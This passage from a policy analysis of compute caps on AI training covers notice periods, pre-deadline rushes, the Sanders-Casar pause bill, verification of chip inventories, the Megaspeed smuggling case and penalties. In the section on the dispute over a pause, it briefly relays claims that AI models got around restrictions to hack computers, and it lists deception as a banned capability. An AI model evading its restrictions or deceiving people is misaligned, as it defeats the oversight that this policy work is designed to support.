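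### Why companies and officials want notice

Some rules require equipment that doesn't exist yet. In January 2001 the US Environmental Protection Agency adopted strict emission standards for heavy-truck engines, to apply from model year 2007. Manufacturers used the six years to develop soot filters, and refineries prepared to make the low-sulphur diesel that the filters need. If the standards had applied immediately, companies could not have sold new trucks.

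The more a cap restricts hardware, the stronger the case for long notice. A developer with 100,000 chips can comply with a cap on single training runs in a day, by ending a run and giving the chips to customers or smaller experiments. But if it rents all its chips at $2 per chip-hour and a cap on installed chips makes it give up half of them overnight, it will still owe about $875 million a year, until the contracts expire, for chips it is not allowed to use.

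Officials have to hire staff, find auditors and decide who qualifies for an exception, so they may need the notice period more than developers do. A reporting-only period of six to nine months can double as the notice period if the government announces the cap when reporting begins.

Companies can also use the notice period to lobby for a weaker cap or for repeal, and they are more likely to succeed if an election falls before the cap becomes binding.

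### Rushes to buy trucks, refrigerants and chips

The 2007 truck standards applied only to new vehicles, so a haulage company could avoid the more expensive engines by buying early. Dealers in the United States sold about 284,000 trucks in the heaviest class in 2006 and about 151,000 in 2007. Part of the drop came from the housing slump, which was reducing demand for freight. Rittenhouse and Zaragoza-Watkins (2018), in *Anticipation and Environmental Regulation*, used monthly sales to separate the effect of the deadline from that of the economy. They found a spike just before the standards took effect and a drop of similar size afterwards. Buyers had mostly brought forward purchases they would have made anyway, but the extra trucks with older engines stayed on the road for years.

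Importers of HFCs, the refrigerants being phased down under the Kigali Amendment, had about a year's notice. Congress ordered cuts in December 2020, and the first limit applied from January 2022. The EPA based companies' allowances on their activity between 2011 and 2019, so importing more in 2021 could not increase a company's share. But HFCs keep for years in a cylinder, and gas that arrived before 2022 needed no allowance, so importers had good reason to stock up, and they did. It is hard to tell how much of the increase in imports was due to the deadline, because trade was also recovering from the pandemic and US officials were investigating whether Chinese producers were selling one common HFC below a fair price.

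Chinese chipmakers had several months' warning of Dutch export controls on advanced lithography machines, which print circuits on silicon. The Dutch government announced its plans in March 2023, and the licence requirement took effect in September. China's share of machine sales at ASML, the Dutch company that dominates the market, rose from 8% in the first quarter of 2023 to 46% in the third. ASML attributed much of this rise to old orders, which it could fill because customers elsewhere had postponed theirs. But Chinese customs figures suggest that buyers were also in some hurry. In December 2023, shortly before the Netherlands withdrew some export licences, China imported $1.1 billion of Dutch lithography machines, about eleven times as much as a year earlier.

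Buyers of AI chips have tried to get ahead of controls that had no announced date. The Financial Times reported in August 2023 that four Chinese internet companies had ordered $5 billion of Nvidia chips, $4 billion of them for delivery in 2024. In October the United States restricted those chips, and the restriction soon took effect without the usual delay, so Nvidia could not simply ship the rest. In April 2025 the government also demanded licences for the H20, a chip Nvidia had designed to comply with the earlier rules. Nvidia had already sold $4.6 billion of H20s that quarter, but it could not ship another $2.5 billion and took a charge of $4.5 billion, mostly for unsold stock and purchase commitments. Demand for H20s had also risen for ordinary commercial reasons, so the early sales overstate how much buyers were rushing to beat controls. Acting without notice kept many orders from arriving,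 but it also lost Nvidia billions on goods that had been legal when it ordered the parts.

### Why a rush may be small

In 1990 the US passed a law limiting sulphur dioxide from power stations, and the limits took effect four years later, in 1995. Some economists predict that such a delay increases pollution, an idea known as the green paradox. Mine owners who expect to sell less coal later have a reason to sell more now, especially if their coal is high in sulphur.

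Di Maria, Lange and van der Werf (2014) tested this in *Should we be worried about the green paradox?*, using the price, energy content and sulphur content of coal delivered to power plants. Coal prices did fall after the announcement. There were some signs that plants burned more coal, but no evidence that they burned more high-sulphur coal, so the announcement does not seem to have raised sulphur dioxide emissions. The study attributes this to market conditions and other regulations in force at the time. Plants can't burn much more coal than electricity demand requires, however cheap it becomes, and many had long-term supply contracts.

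Buyers of trucks and refrigerants had fewer such constraints. They could buy more of the product before the deadline and use it afterwards. A developer is somewhere in between, because it can keep a trained model but most of its chips are already in use. In the AI Futures Project's example of a company's report, research takes 66% of compute, including customer use that feeds into training, and 7% is idle. If the developer stopped all other work, it could increase its research by 41%, from 66,000 chips to 93,000, but it would lose every customer, which few companies would accept.

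Total research computing may therefore rise only a little after an announcement. Its use could change much more, because the developer can postpone experiments and put the chips into one very large run while that is still legal.

### Twelve months' notice of a 10^26 cap

With twelve months' notice, the developer can perform about 1.3×10^27 FLOP before the cap takes effect. That is enough for twelve runs at the size of the cap, or for a single run 12.6 times as large. If the developer keeps buying chips and its capacity grows fourfold over the year, the total rises to about 2.7×10^27 FLOP.

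The single large run is the bigger problem, because nobody may repeat it after the deadline. Developers under the cap can still catch up through better algorithms. If efficiency triples every year and the cap stays at 10^26, the time until a capped run matches the large one is:

10^26 × 3^t = 1.26×10^27, so t = ln 12.6 ÷ ln 3 = about 2.3 years

Those 2.3 years begin when the large run starts. The notice period takes up the first year, so the model stays ahead for about 16 months after the cap takes effect. The table repeats the calculation for other notice periods.

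| Notice | Total with 100,000 chips | Total if capacity grows fourfold a year | Lead of the largest model after the cap binds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 1.1×10^26 FLOP | 1.1×10^26 FLOP | none |
| 3 months | 3.2×10^26 FLOP | 3.8×10^26 FLOP | 10 months |
| 6 months | 6.3×10^26 FLOP | 9.1×10^26 FLOP | 14 months |
| 12 months | 1.3×10^27 FLOP | 2.7×10^27 FLOP | 16 months |
| 24 months | 2.5×10^27 FLOP | 1.4×10^28 FLOP | 16 months |

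If the developer buys no more chips, as the last column assumes, halving the notice from 12 months to 6 shortens the lead by only two months. Extending the notice from 12 months to 24 adds nothing to the lead, because beyond about 11 months the developer does better to start later with improved algorithms than to train for longer. Notice must be well under three months to prevent most of the lead. Longer notice matters mainly because it leaves time to install new hardware.

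These figures are upper limits, because a run that occupies every chip for months risks a lot on one design and would need enough data. However, the leads assume a fixed cap. If the government lowers the cap each year to cancel out better algorithms, a capped run never catches up.

### A trained model does not wear out

A truck bought in December 2006 carried one load at a time, wore out after some years, and meant one fewer sale in 2007. A trained model, by contrast, is a file that can be copied without any loss of quality. At two bytes per parameter, the developer's 500-billion-parameter model takes up one terabyte, which a ten-gigabit-per-second connection can transfer in under 15 minutes. The developer can run as many copies as its chips allow.

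Models usually go out of date because someone trains a better one. A cap delays that, so it raises the value of the last large model trained before the cap. This gives companies a stronger reason to rush than truck buyers had, and a slump need not follow to offset the rush.

The old model also helps its owner train new ones, because it can write training data and smaller models can learn to imitate it. If a cap left the old model's compute out of the new models' totals, as the EU's guidelines do, a developer that had finished a 10^27 run before the cap took effect would have an advantage over a competitor that had waited, because it could pass on part of that run's benefit to every later model while keeping each one within the limit.

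### Ways to limit a rush

A baseline from before the announcement, like the Montreal Protocol's, keeps companies from raising their own limits but does nothing about models trained early.

An interim ceiling directly limits the size of training runs before the final cap takes effect. Suppose the government caps runs at 2×10^26 FLOP from the day of the announcement and at 10^26 a year later. The developer could still do as much computing as before, but its largest model could use only twice the final limit. A run of that size takes 58 days, and if it ends as the final cap takes effect, capped runs will match it within six months instead of 16. The ceiling should count every operation after the announcement, including those in runs already under way. Otherwise a company that expected the announcement could start an enormous run the day before. An interim ceiling takes effect without notice,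 so the government needs the legal power to impose one before it announces anything.

Limits on buying chips work more slowly. During a one-year notice period, a complete freeze on purchases would hold the developer to 1.3×10^27 FLOP instead of 2.7×10^27. Over two years, it would prevent more than four-fifths of the computing that continued growth in chip purchases would allow. But the freeze would also have to start immediately, or companies would rush to buy chips before it began, as the Chinese buyers did.

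In March 2026 Senator Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez, a New York Democrat, proposed a bill that would restrict growth in capacity this way, by immediately stopping the construction or upgrading of new AI data centres. According to Washington Examiner's *Bernie Sanders and AOC announce bill placing moratorium on AI data centers*, the moratorium has no set length and ends only when Congress passes a comprehensive AI law that expressly lifts it. The bill's reasons go beyond dangerous models, and its text, published by the U.S. Congress, mentions Amazon's reported plans to replace at least 600,000 warehouse workers with robots. Under the moratorium, the developer could still train whatever it liked on the 100,000 chips it already has.

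Rules can also remove the incentive to rush training before the cap takes effect. The government could announce that any model above the cap whose training ends after the date of the announcement will need permission for use once the cap takes effect. The UK did something similar when it decided to charge value added tax on private school fees from January 2025. It also taxed advance payments for terms from that date if parents made them on or after 29 July 2024, the day it published the details, so parents could no longer avoid the tax by paying early. The US Constitution forbids punishing people for acts that were legal at the time, but a rule about future use of a model would not punish anyone for having trained it.

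Such a rule has to cover internal use, or a developer could keep the model for its own research. It must also restrict publication from the day of the announcement, because nobody can recall the copies if the developer releases the model file openly during the notice period.

For a cap on single runs, an interim ceiling combined with a rule on existing models seems better than a very short notice period. Officials would get their six to nine months of reports, and developers would gain little by rushing. For a cap on chips, companies need longer notice, and a freeze on purchases is the more useful safeguard.

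### An immediate pause: the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act

The Sanders-Casar bill would pause advanced AI immediately, with no notice, according to *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* (Stan, 2026). The Standard reports that the head of the new department would annually adjust the threshold of 10^25 operations, and that integer operations would count as well as floating-point ones. Counting integer operations would close off one way around the threshold, since some chips can do part of their AI work with integers.

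The threshold is a tenth of the one in the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025, an earlier bill in the U.S. Congress. That bill covers systems trained with more than 10^26 operations and would create a testing programme to give Congress data on which to base later regulation.

During the Sanders-Casar pause, companies could not train, modify or fine-tune covered systems, or deploy any they had not yet released. The bill therefore already contains most of the remedies for a rush to finish models before it becomes law. A developer that finished a large model just before the law passed could not release it or train it further. Models already on the market could apparently stay there. But as The Standard describes it, the ban on modifying them would seem to prevent a company from retraining them to fix a newly discovered weakness.

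If the pause began on day 12 of the developer's 29-day run, the run would have to stop because it would have passed 10^25 FLOP nine days earlier. By then the developer would have spent about $58 million on chip time. Developers save copies of a model throughout training, so it might recover that work by resuming from the last copy if the new rules allowed it.

The pause would end when the Department of Artificial Intelligence was fully staffed and had set the required safety rules. Nobody can say how long that would take. Congress created the US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau in July 2010, and it opened a year later. A new department with unfamiliar technical work could need longer. The president would also have a good deal of control over when the pause ended. A president who opposed AI could prolong it by leaving posts empty, while one who opposed the law could end it early by filling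 them quickly and issuing weak rules.

Permanent duties would follow the pause. Any company that builds or sells advanced AI would need a charter from the department, according to Stan. Roll Call reports that it would also have to submit plans before developing a system and get final approval before releasing it to the public. The bill also bans systems with "superintelligence precursor characteristics", which include the ability to help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, to deceive people, and to modify the system's own functions. This ban doesn't depend on compute, so someone would have to test for each ability, and testers might well find some deception in models that companies already sell.

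Under Sanders and Casar's proposal, people who recklessly breach certain provisions could face fines and up to 20 years in prison, and others could face a ten-year ban from the AI industry. Sanders and Casar compare the prison terms to existing penalties for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. They also propose what they call the "corporate death penalty" for companies.

The sponsors changed their central definition while drafting the bill. Their one-page summary covered AI that could "match or exceed" human performance across a broad range of tasks. In the press release for the introduced bill, reproduced in Orlando Advocate's *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*, the definition covers only AI that exceeds humans across most domains. The later wording makes the permanent ban less likely to apply to systems that exist today.

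### The dispute over an immediate pause

Sanders argues that a gradual approach is wrong when the danger is extreme. He says a driver heading for a cliff should brake, not just ease off the accelerator. The press release cites AI models that have got around restrictions to hack computers, created new viruses and automated research into smarter AI. It adds that companies keep investing hundreds of billions of dollars while claiming to want to slow down. Casar thinks voluntary commitments based on a company's own tolerance for risk would be unacceptable in any other industry.

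Some people who build these systems agree. The *Los Angeles Times* article *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026) quotes Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, a researcher on OpenAI's Safety Systems team, who thinks superintelligence could go extremely well or extremely badly and objects to taking that gamble. Swante Scholz, a Google DeepMind engineer speaking only for himself, thinks the current path will most likely lead to an existential catastrophe. Their support shows that some people inside the companies are worried, but not how many of their colleagues agree.

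Casar acknowledged that some people, including in the tech industry, oppose a compulsory pause at home without an international agreement. Others fear that slower development would make the United States less competitive. The bill directs the new department to work with the State Department on agreements to ban superintelligence, but the domestic pause would not wait for them. If MIRI is right that the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months, the United States could lose its lead during a pause that lasted as long as it took to open the consumer bureau.

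Even some AI safety campaigners have reservations. Brendan Steinhauser, head of the Alliance for Secure AI, praised the sponsors for taking superintelligence seriously but called for "a more measured approach". He had earlier urged Trump and Xi to agree on an enforceable, verifiable deal. Officials would also lose the main benefit of notice under an immediate pause, because the department would have to enforce the prohibition before it had inspectors or reports on who was training what.

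The Senate bill, S. 5493, went to the Committee on Commerce, Science, and Transportation, and the House bill, H.R. 10538, to the Committee on Oversight and Government Reform. Both lapse in January unless their sponsors reintroduce them. Yassamin Ansari, an Arizona Democrat and one of the House bill's original sponsors, wants her party to make a pause its top priority from the first day of the new Congress.

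Developers have already had some notice since 3 September, when the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders announced the plan in *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*. Congress rarely passes a major law in less than several months, and the developer in the example could perform another 10^26 FLOP each month. The bill's poor prospects have probably given companies little reason to hurry so far. That could change if the bill came close to passing, and its sponsors could then add a provision that treats models trained after a fixed earlier date as if the pause had already begun.

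## Checking reported compute and punishing breaches

The US Acid Rain Program, which limits sulphur dioxide from power stations, sets a high standard for enforcing a compute cap. Meters in the chimneys recorded what each plant emitted, and those readings determined the penalty. No such meter exists for compute yet. A regulator would have to combine sales records, inspections, electricity use and other evidence, and the lower the cap, the fewer chips it could safely miss.

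### Meters on smokestacks

The program's limits took effect in 1995 for 263 generating units at some of the dirtiest plants, and in 2000 for more than 2,000 units across the country. Under the federal regulations on eCFR, each allowance permits one ton of sulphur dioxide emissions. The EPA issued its main rules in January 1993, according to its *Acid Rain Program* (1995). The first group of plants had to have continuous monitors by November 1993, over a year before their limits took effect, and the rest by January 1995, five years before theirs.

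A monitor measures the concentration of sulphur dioxide in the chimney gas and how fast the gas flows out, which together give the tons emitted each hour. Owners send the readings every quarter to the EPA, which publishes them. EPA programmes also check the gases that technicians use to calibrate the monitors and the competence of the people who test the chimneys.

Plant owners gain nothing from a broken emissions monitor. If the monitor rarely fails, they may fill a short gap in the data with the average of the readings before and after it. If it fails often, they have to enter higher values, up to the most the plant could have emitted.

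A plant without enough allowances at the end of the year owes $2,000 for each excess ton, adjusted for inflation since 1990. Allowances cost around $130 in the mid-1990s, so the penalty was about 15 times the price of complying. The EPA also deducts allowances to offset the excess (EPA 2015). Failing to pay or to offset the excess is a separate breach of the statute (reproduced by Justia).

In 1995 every plant had enough allowances to cover its emissions, which totalled 5.3 million tons against 8.7 million allowances. Later shortfalls have been rare and small. The meters and penalties explain only part of this compliance, because low-sulphur coal had become cheap and most owners had little reason to cheat. A compute cap that stopped a company from training its next flagship model would be much harder to enforce.

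### What a regulator would have to check

The regulator has to know both where chips are and what they have been used for. Chips can be moved, unlike a power station's chimney, which stays in one place where everyone can see it. The same chip can also be used to train a model one week and to answer customers' queries the next.

*How to Catch a GPU* divides the work into three problems: keeping monitored chips within the rules, tracking new chips, and finding existing chips that nobody has declared. It argues that as a cap falls, finding undeclared chips becomes unmanageable first. Inspectors can cut the power to a monitored site if they cannot verify how it is being used. New chips are fairly easy to track because Taiwan's TSMC does almost all the advanced manufacturing. Yet the eight proposals it reviewed focus mostly on chips that are already under control.

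The paper considers only technical feasibility. In practice, a government would hesitate to switch off a data centre that serves millions of customers just because its inspectors were unsure about some of the work.

Ansari rates 20 hardware mechanisms on a scale from "currently deployable" to "speculative". The table below groups the most relevant ones and adds satellite images and whistleblowers.

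| Method | What it can establish | Readiness | Cost in secrecy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip sales records | How many chips exist and who first bought them | Available now | Low: customers and order sizes |
| Inspections | Whether declared chips are in place and running | Available now, but needs many staff | Moderate: the layout and security of the site |
| Power use and satellite images | That a large facility exists and roughly how busy it is | Available now for large sites | Low |
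| Cloud customer records | Who rented which chips, and for how long | Available now, one provider at a time | Moderate: business plans and personal data |
| Location checks | The region a chip is in | In early use | Low to moderate: the locations of sites |
| On-chip meters and proofs of training | How much a chip computed, and perhaps for what | Years of research needed | Low in theory, but outsiders may gain control over the chip |
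| Whistleblowers | Hidden sites and deliberate deception | Available now | Hard to predict |

### Sales records, inspections and the view from outside

Sales records are the natural place to start an inventory. *How to Catch a GPU* cites Epoch AI data that trace 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to an owner. Of the rest, about 1.1 million are attributed to China and 3.4 million belong to smaller companies or unknown owners. Further work could probably trace many of these, leaving perhaps a million unaccounted for, ten times as many as the developer in the example owns. Knowing who owns a chip also doesn't reveal where it is. Epoch AI had identified the sites of only 15% of the chips, though it had searched just for large facilities.

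Inspectors can check a declared inventory quickly by sampling. Suppose that the developer declares 100,000 chips at one site but has moved 5% of them elsewhere. If inspectors pick 60 serial numbers at random and ask to see those chips, the chance that at least one is missing is:

1 − 0.95^60 = about 95%

Sampling cannot find chips that were never on the list. Inspectors who count every chip in the building can find unlisted ones there, but not those kept elsewhere.

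Large sites can be identified from the air by their cooling equipment. According to *How to Catch a GPU*, a facility with 10,000 H100s gives off about 10 megawatts of heat, and its cooling towers look out of place on a building of only 2,000 square metres. A program for classifying satellite images found every data centre above 10 megawatts in its test sample but missed all four smaller ones. The cooling units for 1,000 H100s resemble those of a hotel or supermarket, and 100 H100s fit in a shipping container.

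This limit of about 10,000 H100s comes from a single analysis of public information, and intelligence agencies may do better. But it assumes that owners don't disguise their sites. If they do, *How to Catch a GPU* cannot rule out hidden facilities of 10,000 to 100,000 H100s.

Electricity records help narrow the search. Data centres draw a large, steady load, but so do aluminium smelters and cryptocurrency mines. The United States has at least 137 cryptocurrency mines, some using far more than 10 megawatts. A company that generates its own power may not appear in the utility's records. Ansari found no published study of how often power data would wrongly identify a site as an AI training facility.

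### Cloud records and whistleblowers

Cloud companies' billing records are useful for checking reported compute on rented chips, as long as the provider knows who its customer is. Ansari expects it will soon be feasible to run bank-style identity checks that cover beneficial owners and the stated purpose of the work. Sharing the results between providers is harder, because competitors would learn about each other's customers and EU privacy law limits some transfers. A regulator could avoid the need for this sharing by collecting the records itself and telling each provider only whether it may supply a customer.

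Employees may know about things that no record shows. Someone has to buy the chips, connect the power and replace failed parts, so even a modest hidden cluster would involve a good number of people. Five of the eight proposals in *How to Catch a GPU* include protection for whistleblowers, and California's SB 53 already protects certain employees of frontier developers who report violations. A compute law could also offer rewards. The US Securities and Exchange Commission pays whistleblowers 10% to 30% of the money it collects in large cases. The law would need to name an office that can receive trade secrets, so that staff have an alternative to staying silent or going public.

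### Location checks and meters inside the chip

A location check measures how long a chip takes to answer a coded message from a server at a known place. No signal travels faster than light, so an answer within 10 milliseconds shows that the chip is at most 1,500 kilometres away. If a server in Singapore received such an answer, it would confirm that the chip was not in Beijing, some 4,500 kilometres away. A slow answer proves much less, because ordinary network delays can also slow the answer from a nearby chip. Ansari cites an estimate that a network of several dozen servers would cost less than $1 million to set up and run for several years.

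The closest equivalent of a smokestack meter would be a counter inside the chip that tracks its computation. Nvidia's H100 already counts floating-point operations, but its counters are designed for debugging, and someone with access to the chip's firmware can reach them. Researchers have proposed two more secure designs. One spreads thousands of tiny security circuits across the chip, each of which stops working unless it regularly receives a signed licence. The other puts a separate processor beside the chip in a sealed enclosure, where it records the chip's work and erases its secret keys if anyone breaks in. The separate processor is easier to protect, but all the chip's data would have to pass through it, and nobody has published figures on how much this would slow the chip.

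A meter would count operations without showing what they were for. Proof-of-training methods are meant to supply that information. The developer saves copies of the model at intervals, and an inspector repeats a few short stretches of training to check whether each produces the next saved copy. The inspector would need a computer that both sides trust, because the copies are among the developer's most valuable secrets. These methods are still at the research stage.

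Ansari's main finding is that the mechanisms an international treaty would need most are the least mature. He cites an estimate of 18 months to four years to develop on-chip mechanisms, and another four years before enough chips have them. If work began in January 2027, they would become widespread sometime between mid-2032 and the end of 2034. A cap that starts at 10^26 FLOP and falls as algorithms improve would become hard to enforce long before then, so the first cap will have to work without on-chip mechanisms.

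A meter that can switch a chip off also raises a political objection, because it gives whoever controls it power over another country's economy. Ansari doubts that better engineering can remove this concern. He thinks the security need not be perfect, however. Breaking the meter only has to cost a company more than obeying the rule. With a government, it may be enough that tampering leaves traces an inspector can find, as with the seals that nuclear inspectors use.

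Training spread over many sites could weaken all these checks. Ansari cites start-ups that have trained models with up to 10 billion parameters across continents over ordinary internet connections. Training such a model on a trillion tokens takes about 6×10^22 FLOP, well below the strictest proposed prohibition of 10^24. The internet researcher Milton Mueller, whom Ansari also cites, argues that AI compute is distributed computing and that governing it would require control over all such computing. His argument overstates the problem for today's largest runs, which depend on large clusters, but it could become a serious objection if the cap fell a long way.

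### What 5,000 undeclared chips can do

Suppose the developer reports 95,000 of its 100,000 chips and runs the other 5,000 in a separate building. The unreported chips are a twentieth of the company's capacity, so they would take about 58 days to reach 10^25 FLOP, compared with just under three days for all 100,000.

The hidden chips would take 19 months to complete a run of 10^26 FLOP but less than six days for one of 10^24. At roughly a kilowatt per chip, including the rest of the server, they would draw 5 megawatts, which is below the size at which the satellite program worked reliably.

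A developer could also hide the same amount of computing by leaving 5% of the hours out of its declared chips' logs. A 5% gap in a yearly total would not stand out under the 30% margin in the EU's guidelines. To detect it, a regulator would have to compare chip-hours, which a company can count almost exactly.

The next table shows how many chips it would take to reach various caps within a year. An inventory that misses that many chips in one place cannot rule out a prohibited run.

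| Cap on a single run | H100s that reach it in a year | Share of the developer's chips | How the site would look |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^27 FLOP | 79,000 | 79% | A very large data centre |
| 10^26 FLOP | 7,900 | 8% | Just under the size that satellites reliably detect |
| 10^25 FLOP | 790 | 0.8% | A building with ordinary cooling units |
| 10^24 FLOP | 79 | 0.08% | A shipping container |

Each time the cap falls tenfold, the inventory has to be ten times as complete. Sales records and a search for large sites would probably be enough for a cap of 10^26. At 10^25, officials would need to account for almost every cluster of several hundred chips, including chips sold years ago. A cap that starts at 10^26 and falls threefold a year would be close to 10^25 after two years, so the search for existing chips should begin during the reporting-only period.

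The calculation treats a year as the longest acceptable delay. A government that expected to find hidden sites within three months could tolerate clusters four times as large.

### The Megaspeed case

US controls on chip exports to China offer the best evidence of how enforcement works in practice. As it would under a cap, the government has to find out where chips are after they are sold, and some buyers have strong reasons to mislead it.

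Megaspeed, a Singapore cloud company founded in 2023, bought about $2 billion worth of Nvidia's most advanced chips within a year, according to 聯合新聞網's *禁售的輝達AI晶片是否流向中國？*, which relays a New York Times investigation. At $40,000 each, that would be about 50,000 chips. They went to data centres in Malaysia and Indonesia. US officials visited a Malaysian subsidiary in September 2024 and found some of the chips still in their boxes. The officials suspected that the chips might be headed to China but had no firm evidence.

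The Department of Justice (2026) has published a timeline of the case. The Commerce Department opened an investigation in 2024 after noticing suspicious activity. In May 2025 it asked Nvidia for records of direct and indirect sales to Megaspeed. In June Nvidia stopped selling to Megaspeed, and American agents and the Singapore police inspected the company together. The Justice Department then took over the criminal investigation.

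The Korea Times' *US blacklists Megaspeed cloud company linked to Nvidia scandal* (2026) reports that the Commerce Department added Megaspeed and six linked companies to its Entity List on 23 November 2026. That was 17 months after the inspection, enough time for 5,000 H100s to perform about 9×10^25 FLOP. Companies on the list need permission to receive US exports, which officials are likely to refuse, but Megaspeed keeps all the chips it already has.

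Nobody has publicly proved that Megaspeed diverted chips. Legal 500's *The Megaspeed Investigation* (2026) notes that the official statement announces no charges, and Megaspeed says it obeys US export controls. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told a Senate committee on 3 December that Nvidia had found no proof either, although Megaspeed had blocked some inspections of shipments. He acknowledged that other buyers had smuggled Nvidia chips into China and blamed "our customers' customers' customer", according to The Korea Times' *Jensen Huang acknowledges Nvidia chip smuggling in bruising Senate hearing* (2026).

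Stopping sales to one company may not stop sales to its affiliates. According to Tom's Hardware's *US government confirms criminal investigation into Singapore company*, the New York Times reported that a Malaysian subsidiary kept receiving large shipments for eight months after Nvidia's ban. Nvidia says it had the Commerce Department's permission to ship to Megaspeed. The newspaper also reported that Commerce agents worked on the case for months until Nvidia's lawyers contacted them, and that the case then moved to the Justice Department. Lau and colleagues, who relay this account, add that a Commerce spokesman said the department had followed proper procedure.

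Other cases have gone further, and the Justice Department counts 17 defendants in six investigations into alleged smuggling worth billions of dollars. These cases show that investigators can build prosecutions, but they don't show what share of the smuggling investigators find.

A compute law could avoid some of the delay by making it a breach to refuse an inspection, with an immediate penalty, so that officials would not first have to prove what the company was hiding. It could also let officials suspend new chip deliveries for a short, fixed period while they investigated.

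### Renting chips abroad

Chinese companies could also use restricted chips without importing them. In October 2023 the United States prohibited the export of advanced chips to other countries "for an entity" with headquarters in China. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) explains that the rule did not expressly address renting out the chips' computing power. Data centres in Southeast Asia grew quickly to meet Chinese demand for rented computing power. MeriTalk's *Commerce, Justice Detail Megaspeed Probe; AI Chip Controls Tighten* (2026) describes a letter in which Senator Maria Cantwell cited reports that Alibaba and ByteDance had trained models on advanced Nvidia chips in overseas data centres.

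Under a rule that took effect on 19 November 2026, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) requires suppliers to get a licence if they know that a data centre will give a company based in China, or in another country under a US arms embargo, access to more than 12 million units of "total processing performance" (TPP). According to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026), the limit applies to a single data centre or to several linked ones, and the rule can cover chips that are already installed if their use changes.

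TPP multiplies a chip's peak speed, in trillions of operations per second, by the length in bits of the numbers it works with. Halving that length usually doubles the speed, so the score stays about the same. This avoids the EU count's problem of treating operations of every precision alike. The limit equals about 750 H100s, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). At 40% utilisation, that many chips would need nearly 13 months for a run of 10^25 FLOP. The new rule therefore calls for suppliers to keep track of customers at roughly the scale that a 10^25 cap would require.

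Companies are responsible for much of the checking. Suppliers must ask whether a data centre's customers have Chinese owners, and must treat a refusal to answer as a warning sign, according to Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026). Data centres that already serve such customers have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence. But a supplier knows only about its own deliveries, so if a customer rents from several unconnected data centres, perhaps no supplier will know the total. A central register would help, and Malaysia is moving towards one by requiring data centres to disclose their chip imports and power use.

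BIS also claims that the 2023 rule always prohibited these rentals, though many companies had understood the law differently. A compute law should specify from the start whether rented computing counts as the customer's, the provider's or both, because companies cannot plan for a limit they learn about three years later.

### Nvidia's location checks

On 30 November 2026, Nvidia began requiring newer cloud companies outside the United States to install its Fleet Intelligence software. The software uses data from the servers and the delay in their communications to assess whether chips are where they should be (EconoTimes, *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations*, 2026). It covers more than 100,000 chips so far. That would be enough to cover every chip the example developer owns, but it is only about 0.5% of the 20.2 million in Epoch AI's count.

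Nvidia also plans physical checks after delivery, but TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached* reports that the company has not disclosed any penalties. Nvidia could presumably refuse further sales, but it would lose revenue. Huang (2026) concedes in his written testimony, *Statement of Jensen Huang*, that no company can stop smuggling alone, and he calls for industry and government to work together.

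The requirement shows that location checks have moved beyond research. Nvidia has not published error rates, so it is not yet clear how well the checks work against someone trying to fake a chip's location. Regulators would also need to receive the results directly, since a seller may be slow to report a good customer. Congress is considering the Chip Security Act, which would require location checks for exported advanced chips. These checks would help with an inventory, but a chip in the right building can still be used for a prohibited run.

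### Comparing penalties

| Penalty | Example | What officials have to show | When it takes effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automatic charge | $2,000 per excess ton under the Acid Rain Program | The measured amount exceeds the limit | Soon after the yearly count |
| Share of turnover | Up to 3% under the EU AI Act | A breach, after a formal procedure | After an investigation and perhaps an appeal |
| Loss of permission or supplies | The US Entity List | A risk to national security or foreign policy | At once, for new purchases |
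| Prison | Up to 20 years in a chip-smuggling case | Criminal intent, beyond reasonable doubt | After a trial |

An automatic charge is quick and predictable, and officials cannot waive it for a favoured company. But it needs a measurement that nobody can seriously dispute, which rules out compute estimates with a 30% margin. Automatic charges would work better for breaches that are easy to establish, such as late reports, blocked inspections and missing logs.

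The regulator could handle missing logs much as the Acid Rain rule handles broken monitors, by counting every undocumented chip-hour as prohibited research at the chip's peak speed. If a developer had no records for 1% of its chip-hours over a year, this would add 3.2×10^25 FLOP to its research total, instead of the 1.3×10^25 that the chips would perform at 40% utilisation. This would give the developer a good reason to keep complete records.

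For deliberate breaches, the size of the fine matters more. A fine deters a company that thinks only of money if the fine multiplied by the chance of detection exceeds the gain. If a developer would earn $500 million from a prohibited model and expects a 20% chance of detection, the fine would have to exceed $2.5 billion. A fine of 3% of turnover would be that large only for a company with a turnover of more than $83 billion. Better detection therefore deters breaches as much as harsher penalties do. If the chance of detection rose to 80%, a fine of just over $625 million would be enough.

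Losing access to chips or cloud computing can hurt a developer more than a fine, because the developer cannot train its next model without them. A government can also cut off access before a court has decided the case, which makes this penalty fast but open to abuse. A short suspension that lapses unless a judge extends it would limit the risk of abuse.

The threat of prison can deter executives who might otherwise treat fines as a business expense. It suits falsified reports and hidden sites, where prosecutors can prove intent, but is a poor response to a disputed estimate. Engineers who risked prison for an honest mistake about utilisation might hesitate to report it. The Sanders-Casar bill would extend prison terms to certain reckless breaches.

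None of these penalties removes the prohibited model. Under the Acid Rain Program, a plant that emits too much in one year must make up for it later. The same could work for a limit on yearly compute, but a developer that exceeds a cap on a single run keeps the benefit for as long as it can use the model. A compute law should therefore let officials order the developer to stop using the model and delete it. The US Federal Trade Commission did something similar in 2021, when it required the photo app company Everalbum to delete facial-recognition models built from customers' photos without proper consent. An order under a compute law would also have to cover smaller models trained to imitate the prohibited one.

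## Keeping or revising an announced schedule

Penalties for exceeding a cap mean little to a company that expects the government to drop the cap before it binds. Preparing for a limit costs money, and the company loses that money if the limit never arrives. Suppose that a cap on installed chips will make the developer with 100,000 chips give up half of them in a year. If it does nothing and the cap binds, the unusable chips will cost it about $875 million a year. If it gives up the chips early and the government withdraws the cap, it loses perhaps $500 million in profit. Preparing makes sense only if p, the probability that the cap will bind, is high enough:

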